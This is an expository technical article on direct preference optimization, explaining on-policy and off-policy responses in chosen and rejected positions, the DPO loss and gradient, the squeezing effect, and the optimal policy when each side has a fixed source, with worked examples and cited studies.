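# On-Policy and Off-Policy Responses as the Chosen or Rejected Side of a Preference Pair

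## What makes a response on-policy or off-policy?

Preference training is usually one of the later stages of training a large language model. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The aim is to make text like the chosen response more likely relative to text like the rejected one. The best-known method that doesn't use reinforcement learning is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

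A response is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy if a human or another model wrote it. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Either kind of response can be the chosen or the rejected one in a pair. The effect of moving a source from one side to the other depends on how the training loss treats probabilities.

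### The probability of a response

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Sampling a response means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until an end marker comes up. The probability of the whole response is then a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

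$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before that token.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The product of hundreds of probabilities is usually very small, so researchers add their logarithms instead, which gives −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 here. Log probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a log probability of about −107.

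The same sum works for text that the model did not generate. For a paragraph written by a human, adding up the log probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it, gives the log probability of the whole paragraph under the model. Training on off-policy responses depends on this calculation.

### From imitation to preference

After pre-training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good responses and raise their log probability, with no rejected side. In the classic pipeline, which Rafailov and colleagues summarize, the SFT model then generates two responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to earn higher scores.

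The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference. For two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

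Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and DPO relies on this.

The reinforcement learning stage does not maximize reward alone. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts:

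$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose only two responses are possible, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.37, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.51. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing divergence from the reference model: a reward model is accurate only on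 text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its starting point is that the penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

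$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in rewards. The troublesome term cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal one yields the loss for a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$:

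$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big)$$

Training minimizes the average of this over all pairs.

The log-ratio $h(y)$ of a response is its log probability under the policy $\pi_\theta$ minus its log probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of +2 means training has made the response about seven times as likely as at the start. The log-ratio multiplied by beta acts as an implicit reward.

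Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −80 and the rejected response −60, as might happen if a stranger wrote the first and the model generated the second. Before the first update, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The 20-point gap does not affect the loss. If training then moves the chosen response to −78 and the rejected one to −65, the log-ratios are +2 and −5. Their difference is 7, and with beta at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.40. Under DPO, the pair now counts as correctly ordered, although the rejected response is still far more probable. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point formally: the decision implicit in DPO compares ratios to the reference model, and raw probabilities do not determine it. The loss would also be 0.40 if the chosen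 response had dropped to −83 and the rejected one to −70. This is how likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls along with the loss, can occur.

The gradient shows how the loss changes with the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\, [\,g_c - g_r\,]$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log probability under the policy, and $g_r$ is the same for the rejected response. The reference model is frozen, so it adds no gradient. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen response up, as SFT would, and the second pushes the rejected response down. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) calls this downward push a negative gradient. The weight $w$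 is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong order. It starts at one half for every pair, rises toward one if the policy gets the pair badly wrong, and shrinks toward zero when the chosen response's implicit reward is far above the rejected one's. In the example above, it has dropped to 0.33.

Beta controls how strongly the policy is held to the reference model. In the exact solution, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds over the other are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1, so smaller values allow much larger changes from the reference model.

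The DPO loss is computed the same way whether a human or a model wrote each response. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of DPO's advantages, since it allows training on another model's text. The source can still matter, but only through the text itself, which affects how likely the response is under the policy and which parameters its gradient moves.

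### Degrees of off-policyness

"On-policy" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use the word only for data from the exact current version of the model. People who work on preference training also use it for samples from the same edition of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint saved just before preference training began. The loose sense is the practical one for DPO, because under the strict sense a stored sample stops being on-policy after a single update.

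Even reinforcement learning tends not to follow the strict rule. Tajwar and colleagues point out that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, may make several updates on one sample, with a safeguard against responses whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. Other systems generate new samples while still training on earlier ones, as *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes. For such systems, *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a response's policy age as the gap between the version of the policy that generated the response and the version that trains on it. A response with a policy age of zero is strictly on-policy.

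Age only applies to samples from versions of the model itself. Samples from other models in the same family are more off-policy, and those from unrelated models and humans are more off-policy still. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), for instance, trains Zephyr-7B on its own samples, on a set from other models, and on a set from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the paper describes as distant from Zephyr.

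A rough common measure is the response's log probability under the model about to be trained. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used it to build a five-step scale in *Conditional misalignment*. They used SFT rather than preference pairs, but the method carries over. Five models answered the same 5,062 trivia prompts, and the researchers ranked the five answers to each prompt by log probability. The most likely answers formed the most on-policy dataset, and the least likely formed the most off-policy one. The ranking had to be done separately for each model being trained. DeepSeek-V3.1's own answers dominated its most on-policy dataset, and the same was true for Qwen3-32B.

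Log probability is only a rough measure of whether a response is on-policy. Longer responses have lower log probabilities because they have more tokens, so comparing responses of different lengths requires a per-token average. Because sampling is random, a model also sometimes generates text to which it assigns low probability. And a human can write a response that almost any model would have produced, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A response's origin and its probability are therefore separate properties, though they usually go together, and the DPO gradient depends only on the probability.

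### Offline, iterative and online DPO

How on-policy the data remain also depends on when they are collected. In offline DPO, all the pairs exist before training starts and never change. Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe is offline but begins on-policy, with people labeling two responses per prompt drawn from the reference model before training starts. They also expected practitioners to reuse public datasets. If the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they recommend first fitting the reference model to the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the distribution that produced the data.

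*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways in which offline training becomes off-policy. The responses often come from a different model, and even when they don't, the policy moves away from them as it learns. To address this, the paper uses online DPO, in which the current policy generates two responses to a prompt at every step, another language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair.

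Iterative DPO lies between these. The policy trains on a whole batch of pairs, generates new responses, and trains again. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls such methods only partially online because the data arrive in batches, and notes that the batches may also contain off-policy responses.

Lanchantin and colleagues put all of this on one scale, the number of parameter updates $s$ between refreshes of the generating model. Online DPO has $s = 1$, and offline DPO has $s = \infty$ because the generating model is never refreshed. They also tested values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. Refreshing the reference model is a separate choice, and they sometimes kept it fixed and sometimes updated it along with the generating model.

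### Four combinations of source and side

With two sources and two sides, there are four kinds of pair.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | A realistic way such pairs arise |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | On-policy | The model generates several responses, a judge scores them, and the best and worst form a pair |
| Off-policy | On-policy | A human's or stronger model's answer goes against the model's own |
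| On-policy | Off-policy | The model's own answer goes against a weaker model's |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | A developer downloads a static public dataset of other models' responses |

For the first row, Lanchantin and colleagues scored samples for open-ended requests with a reward model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For mathematics problems, they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one, skipping any problem where the samples were all right or all wrong. The last row covers much everyday practice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists UltraFeedback and HelpSteer among five widely used open DPO datasets. The last row also includes newly generated pairs. Lambert describes how the developers of the open models SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

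The row a pair belongs in depends on both the data and the model being trained. The same responses can be on-policy for the model that generated them and off-policy for every other model. One dataset can also contain pairs from several rows. For Tülu 3, another open model, the developers added the model's own responses to a larger pool from other models, so either response in a pair could be on-policy.

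The table doesn't show how each response came to be chosen or rejected. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses two cases. In the first, a Bradley–Terry judge compares two existing responses and labels one chosen, so either can win. In the second, every chosen response comes from one fixed distribution and every rejected response from another, with no judge comparing them. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly and the human expert makes a mistake. A competent judge would choose the model's solution, but a rule that always chooses the human's would reject it, and DPO would then make the correct solution less likely.

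Using a judge does not make a response's side fully independent of its source. If the pool contains a strong model and a weak policy, the strong model will win most of the comparisons, so the pairs will look almost the same as if a rule had always put its responses on the chosen side.

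## What does one training step do to likely and unlikely text?

A DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal weight. Probabilities must sum to one, so the update moves probability between responses. How much moves between the chosen and rejected responses, and how much moves to or from other responses, depends on how likely each of the two was before the update. This is easiest to see in a simplified model that picks whole responses from a list, as if each were a single token.

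### A DPO step on whole responses

Each response $i$ on the list has a logit $z_i$, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function, which language models also use to choose tokens, turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in $\log p_c - \log p_r$, the gap between the chosen and rejected log probabilities, which leaves $z_c - z_r$. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through this gap. A gradient step therefore raises the chosen logit by $s$, lowers the rejected logit by $s$, and leaves every other logit unchanged, where $s$ is the learning rate times the factors $\beta$ and $w$ in the DPO gradient.

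The other responses still change in probability, because the sum in the denominator has changed. For a small step, the logarithm of that sum changes by $s(p_c - p_r)$. Subtracting this from each logit's own change gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta \log p_c &\approx s\,(1 + p_r - p_c) \\
\Delta \log p_r &\approx -s\,(1 - p_r + p_c) \\
\Delta \log p_{\text{other}} &\approx s\,(p_r - p_c)
\end{aligned}$$

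The last line shows that a training step raises the probability of every response outside the pair when the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one, and lowers it when the chosen response is more likely.

Suppose $s = 0.1$, the chosen response has probability 0.01, the rejected one has 0.60, and all other responses together have 0.39. This is roughly the situation when an off-policy response is chosen over an on-policy one. The rejected response loses about 0.0246, but the chosen one gains only 0.0016. The remaining 0.0230 goes to responses outside the pair. If the two probabilities are swapped, the chosen response gains 0.0246 and the rejected one loses only 0.0016, so almost all of the gain comes from responses outside the pair.

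| Chosen / rejected | Starting probabilities | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy / on-policy | 0.01 / 0.60 | +0.0016 | −0.0246 | +0.0230 |
| On-policy / off-policy | 0.60 / 0.01 | +0.0246 | −0.0016 | −0.0230 |
| On-policy / on-policy | 0.30 / 0.30 | +0.0300 | −0.0300 | 0 |
| Off-policy / off-policy | 0.01 / 0.01 | +0.0010 | −0.0010 | 0 |

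In every row, the gap between the two log probabilities widens by 0.2, so a first update reduces the DPO loss by the same amount, but the effects on the model are very different. When the chosen response is unlikely and the rejected one is likely, the model mostly learns to stop giving its usual answer, and it gives whatever else was already on the list instead. With the sides reversed, it mostly learns to give its usual answer more often.

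Researchers often see chosen responses lose probability during DPO, which contradicts the simplified model. In that model, the chosen response gains probability at every step because $1 + p_r - p_c$ is always positive.

### Tokens and their contexts

A language model has no single logit for a whole response, but a new set of token logits at each position. Call the prompt and the tokens before that position the context. Within one context, the derivative of a token's log probability with respect to the logits is

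$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j = y] - p_j$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the token $y$ itself and 0 for all others. Pushing $y$ up raises its own logit by $s(1-p_y)$ and lowers each competing logit by $s\,p_j$. Pushing $y$ down does the opposite. In the list model both responses share one context, so the $p_j$ terms from the two pushes cancel, which is why only two logits moved.

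Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response begins "The capital is Canberra, an inland city", and the rejected one begins "The capital is Sydney, a port". Over "The capital is", both the tokens and the contexts match, so the two gradients cancel completely. At the next word, the context is still shared but the tokens differ, so the calculation for whole responses applies. After that, the contexts differ too. The chosen response does not contain the context "The capital is Sydney,", so no upward push offsets the downward push on what follows. Long responses usually diverge within a few words, so most of the rejected text receives only the negative gradient.

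Ren and Sutherland (2024) draw the same distinction in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. The two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, and the effects of the downward push dominate when the contexts are dissimilar. Real networks fall between these cases because all contexts share the same parameters, and an update in one context also affects others with similar internal representations.

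### The squeezing effect

The negative gradient alone raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so likely tokens get the largest boost. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes one step with $s = 1$. The table compares pushing down the least likely token with pushing down the most likely one, and also shows the effect of pushing each one up.

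| Update | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Push A down | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Push D up | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Push A up | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by less than 0.01, yet A gains 0.10. More than nine-tenths of that gain comes from B and C, which were not in the training data. Pushing A down is much more intuitive, since the probability it loses is spread over the alternatives.

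Ren and Sutherland named the first of these outcomes the squeezing effect. To first order, when training pushes down token $y$, any other token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum is the chance that two independent draws from the model produce the same token, so it measures how peaked the distribution is. In the example it is 0.54. When D is the target, B's probability falls because $0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21$ is less than 0.54. When A is the target, even D's probability rises, because $0.01 + 0.70 = 0.71$ is more than 0.54. Squeezing is therefore worse when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected token is less likely.

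Raising the probability of a likely token or lowering that of an unlikely one sharpens the model's distribution, while the opposite updates flatten it. If the chosen response is on-policy and the rejected one is off-policy, raising the first and lowering the second therefore both tend to sharpen the distribution.

Ren and Sutherland proved two parts of the squeezing effect for a softmax classifier. The rejected item always loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining items always gains. The other patterns are tendencies, which they illustrated with a 50-class classifier. When all the classes were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. When the distribution was concentrated on classes 5 to 11, pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. But when they instead pushed down class 42, which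 started with a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 rose sharply and everything else fell, including classes 6, 9 and 10. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 classes, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

Class 11 stands in for an on-policy rejected response, and class 42 for an off-policy one. The analogy is reasonable but loose, since on-policy responses contain some unlikely tokens and off-policy ones contain many likely ones. The effect of a training step at each position depends on the probability of the particular token there.

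### Where the probability goes in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models by running off-policy DPO on several small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 pairs each from two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated prompts, and random strings of words.

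The relative probabilities changed as the loss was designed to change them. The probability of chosen responses fell more slowly than that of rejected ones, and the same was true of their paraphrases, even though the model never trained on the paraphrases. But all four probabilities fell, which left open where the lost probability had gone.

Ren and Sutherland went through each chosen response position by position and recorded the log probability of whichever token the model ranked first there. During DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90, so DPO strengthened the model's existing first choices faster than SFT had taught it the desired text. Those first choices may not make a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening explains why models sometimes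 get stuck repeating phrases after preference training.

A further experiment varied the length of SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. After longer SFT, the probabilities of all the tracked responses fell faster during DPO. The one-step rule predicts this, since longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

This evidence has two gaps. First, the total that rose from −113 to −63 was measured in contexts from the chosen responses, but the lone negative gradient acts in contexts from the rejected ones. It can affect the chosen contexts only through shared parameters, and the softmax calculation does not show how strong that effect is. Second, Ren and Sutherland probed only off-policy DPO, because on-policy responses keep changing and are hard to follow with a fixed set of texts. Their case that on-policy rejected responses cause less squeezing therefore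 rests on the classifier and on indirect tests.

### Making the rejected response more likely first

Ren and Sutherland indirectly tested whether pushing down unlikely text does the damage. If it does, making that text more likely beforehand should help, so they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended fitting the reference model to the chosen responses of an off-policy dataset. Including the rejected responses brings them closer to on-policy before DPO starts to push them down.

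The test used Qwen1.5-1.8B, two epochs of SFT and the Anthropic-HH pairs. On about 1,000 test prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged the resulting model against one trained with SFT on chosen responses only.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate of the new recipe, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate of the new recipe, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
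| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new recipe was slightly worse than the standard one before DPO, as expected after training a model to imitate bad answers, but better afterward. The probabilities of other responses fell more slowly, and those of the model's first-choice tokens rose less. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the two judges' results differ by up to 14 points and the experiment used one small model and one dataset. The new recipe also had twice as many responses in its SFT data, but extra training alone seems an unlikely explanation because the model was worse until DPO began.

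Another approach is to weaken the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. DPO's weight $w$ can reduce it, but $w$ depends on log-ratios to the reference model, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 no matter how improbable the rejected text is. The weight also falls slowly. With beta at 0.1, it is still 0.20 after the rejected response has become a million times less likely, if the chosen response's probability has not changed.

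Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, add a second brake. They work with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and blame squeezing on "easy negatives", meaning rejected responses to which the model already gives almost no probability. Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a cooling weight:

$$w_{\text{cool}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}(y_r) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

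Here $\bar{\ell}(y_r)$ is the average log probability per token of the rejected response, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the transition is. With a threshold of −3 and $\tau = 1$, a rejected response averaging −1 per token keeps 88% of its log-ratio, and one averaging −6 keeps only 5%. The formula doesn't take the source of the text into account. In the main experiments, GPT-4o produced the rejected captions by slightly altering the chosen ones.

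The researchers compared the method with standard DPO on image captioning, training on 10,000 simple examples and checking the output distribution on 1,000 others. Standard DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, compared with 50–60% with cooling. The total variation distance from the starting model, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, was about 0.45 with standard DPO and 0.15 with cooling. Standard DPO also raised the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.25, making the model's confidence a less reliable indicator of its accuracy. With cooling, the error stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

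It is less clear how much the cooling weight itself improved the captions. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the score only to 141.5. Training on all rejected captions, including the extremely easy ones, lowered it to 137.4, which supports the diagnosis. But removing a modified SFT stage that came before DPO lowered it almost as much, to 137.6. Zhang and colleagues describe that stage as keeping rejected captions from becoming too unlikely, but its formula penalizes the model when they become too likely. Ren and Sutherland did the opposite, so the two results don't jointly support a single remedy.

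Pushing rejected responses down less strongly also reduced squeezing in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent" rather than to negative gradients as such.

### Does the rejected gradient outgrow the chosen one?

A different explanation for DPO's behavior starts from the loss. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate it with respect to the two probabilities. In the notation used here, their result is

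$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_c} = -\frac{\beta w}{p_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_r} = \frac{\beta w}{p_r}$$

The derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, $p_r$, is larger than the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, $p_c$, by a factor of $p_c/p_r$. If the chosen response has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 500. As the rejected probability approaches zero, its derivative goes to infinity (for beta below 1) while the chosen one's goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops teaching the model the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.

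Training adjusts parameters rather than adjusting probabilities directly, so the conclusion doesn't follow, even though the algebra is right. A small change in a logit changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is about 0.001 times for the rejected response in the example and 0.25 times for the chosen one. Multiplying the derivatives above by these factors cancels the $1/p$ and leaves a logit gradient of size $\beta w(1-p)$ for each response. Even if the two responses have separate contexts, the rejected response's gradient is then about 2 times as large as the chosen one's, instead of 500 times. If they share a context, their logits move by exactly equal amounts.

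The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses always have the same size, $\beta w$. Yan and colleagues call reward model training balanced because the derivatives with respect to the two rewards are equal in size. DPO's derivatives with respect to its two implicit rewards are also equal in size.

A milder version of the claim holds. Because of the factor $1-p$, a rejected token gets a stronger push as it becomes less likely. The factor is 0.40 at a probability of 0.60 and nearly 1, its upper limit, at 0.001. Meanwhile, $w$ shrinks for both responses together. The rejected side can therefore pull somewhat harder than the chosen side, but the imbalance is bounded.

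Yan and colleagues also trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while responses in no training pair gained probability. Since each response was a single item, the calculation for whole responses implies that a step on a pair must raise the probability of its chosen response, whatever the ratio of the derivatives. The later fall must come from something the calculation leaves out, most plausibly the weights that the prompts share.

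They recommend slowing the fall in the rejected response's probability, which also fits the squeezing account. One of their methods uses separate values of beta for the chosen and rejected sides. With the chosen side's beta at 0.1, lowering the rejected side's beta improved the model's poems, but going below about 0.08 brought no consistent further gain. When they tried all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses in larger models, DPO worked best with on-policy responses on both sides.

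### From one step to a whole training run

The calculations so far concern a single update. A training run makes thousands, and the probabilities that determine each flow keep changing. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue that extending the one-step squeezing result to explain a whole DPO run can be misleading, because the upward and downward pushes interact during training.

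One study splits the DPO gradient into a positive half, from the chosen responses, and a negative half, from the rejected ones. After training, it collects the final model's answers to prompts that were not in the training data. It then uses checkpoints saved earlier in the run to calculate whether a small step along each half would have made those answers more or less likely. A positive score means that the half was pushing the model toward its final behavior. The scores closely matched the actual effects of single updates.

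They first tried this on a method that uses only negative gradients to make a model forget certain answers. The scores were positive throughout, so making text less likely did steer the model toward particular replacements, which fits the squeezing account. But when they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, the positive half accounted for most of the steering on new prompts from the same dataset, and the negative half had no clear effect.

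For prompts from a different dataset, the positive half moved the model toward its final answers early in training, while the negative half worked against it. Later, the roles reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal. The opposing half still seemed useful, because removing the negative half early or the positive half late reduced the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues interpret the opposing half as a form of regularization that keeps the other half from moving the model too far.

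They then built a version of DPO that starts with most of the weight on chosen responses and gradually shifts it to rejected ones. Standard DPO had a 72.1% win rate against the SFT model with Qwen3-1.7B and 67.1% with Llama3-8B. Alternative schedules of the new method scored 84–88% with Qwen3-1.7B and 70–78% with Llama3-8B. These results don't fit well with a simple reading of the squeezing effect, under which late training should be the worst time to concentrate on pushing down rejected responses, because they are usually less likely by then.

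The squeezing calculation is still correct for each step, but it doesn't determine whether the accumulated changes help or harm. A sharper distribution is a problem if the model's most likely outputs are bad, and much less of one if earlier training has already improved them. The scores from Wang and colleagues don't show this either, since they measure movement toward the final answers, not the quality of those answers.

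The same researchers also ran online DPO, with Qwen3-1.7B generating two new responses per prompt before each update and a reward model ranking them. The roles switched again, with the negative half starting to push toward the final answers by step 120 of 240 and the positive half pushing away from them by step 150. This was a single run, but it suggests that the switch is not limited to off-policy data.

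## What policy does training aim at when each side has a fixed source?

Another way to study DPO is to ask which policy would minimize the loss if training ran to completion on unlimited data. Pan and colleagues answer this for pairs in which one source always supplies the chosen response and another always supplies the rejected one. Let $W(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen source writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $L(y \mid x)$ be the same for the rejected source. If the two sources write independently, the best policy under the DPO loss is

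$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{W(y \mid x)}{L(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula contains no measure of quality. It rewards a response for being more common in the chosen source than in the rejected one.

### Deriving the formula

For any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the data contain $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $W(a)L(b)$, and the reverse with probability $W(b)L(a)$. Among pairs of $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is chosen are therefore $W(a)L(b)$ to $W(b)L(a)$.

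DPO predicts that $a$ wins with probability $\sigma(\beta[h(a)-h(b)])$, where $h$ is the log-ratio to the reference model. The average loss is lowest when the predicted odds equal the actual odds, which means

$$\beta\,[h(a)-h(b)] = \log\frac{W(a)}{L(a)} - \log\frac{W(b)}{L(b)}$$

Setting $h(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{W(y)}{L(y)}$ plus a constant satisfies this for every pair at once, and exponentiating gives the formula.

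Pan and colleagues stress that their result doesn't assume Bradley–Terry preferences. The assumption is unnecessary because two independent sources produce the same win rates as a Bradley–Terry judge whose reward is $\log(W/L)$. DPO therefore treats the labels the same way whether they come from that judge or from a rule based on which source wrote each response.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows that, in general, the optimal odds between two responses equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by their odds in the data raised to the power $1/\beta$. This exponent is 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

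### Two mirror cases

Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name, only three answers are possible, and all three are equally good. The model suggests Luna, Milo and Pip with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Human writers suggest them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the optimal policy when the human answer is always chosen and the model's is always rejected, and when the roles are reversed.

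| Name | Model at the start | Humans | Model always loses, beta 1 | Model always loses, beta 0.1 | Model always wins, beta 1 | Model always wins, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.925 |
| Milo | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.075 |
| Pip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.05 | 0.00002 |

When the model's response is always the rejected one and beta is 0.1, the optimum puts over 99% of the probability on Pip, a name that humans suggest only a fifth of the time. Pip is chosen in 71% of its pairs with Luna, which is odds of 2.4 to 1. With this beta, the optimum multiplies Pip's starting odds against Luna by the tenth power of 2.4, or about 6,340, which raises them from 1 to 6 to about 1,060 to 1. When the model's response is always the chosen one, the optimum puts about 93% on Luna and almost none on Pip.

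With beta at 0.1, the formula becomes $W^{10}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{9}$ if the model's responses are always rejected, which favours responses that the model rarely writes and the other source writes more often. If the model's responses are always chosen, the formula becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{11}/L^{10}$, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

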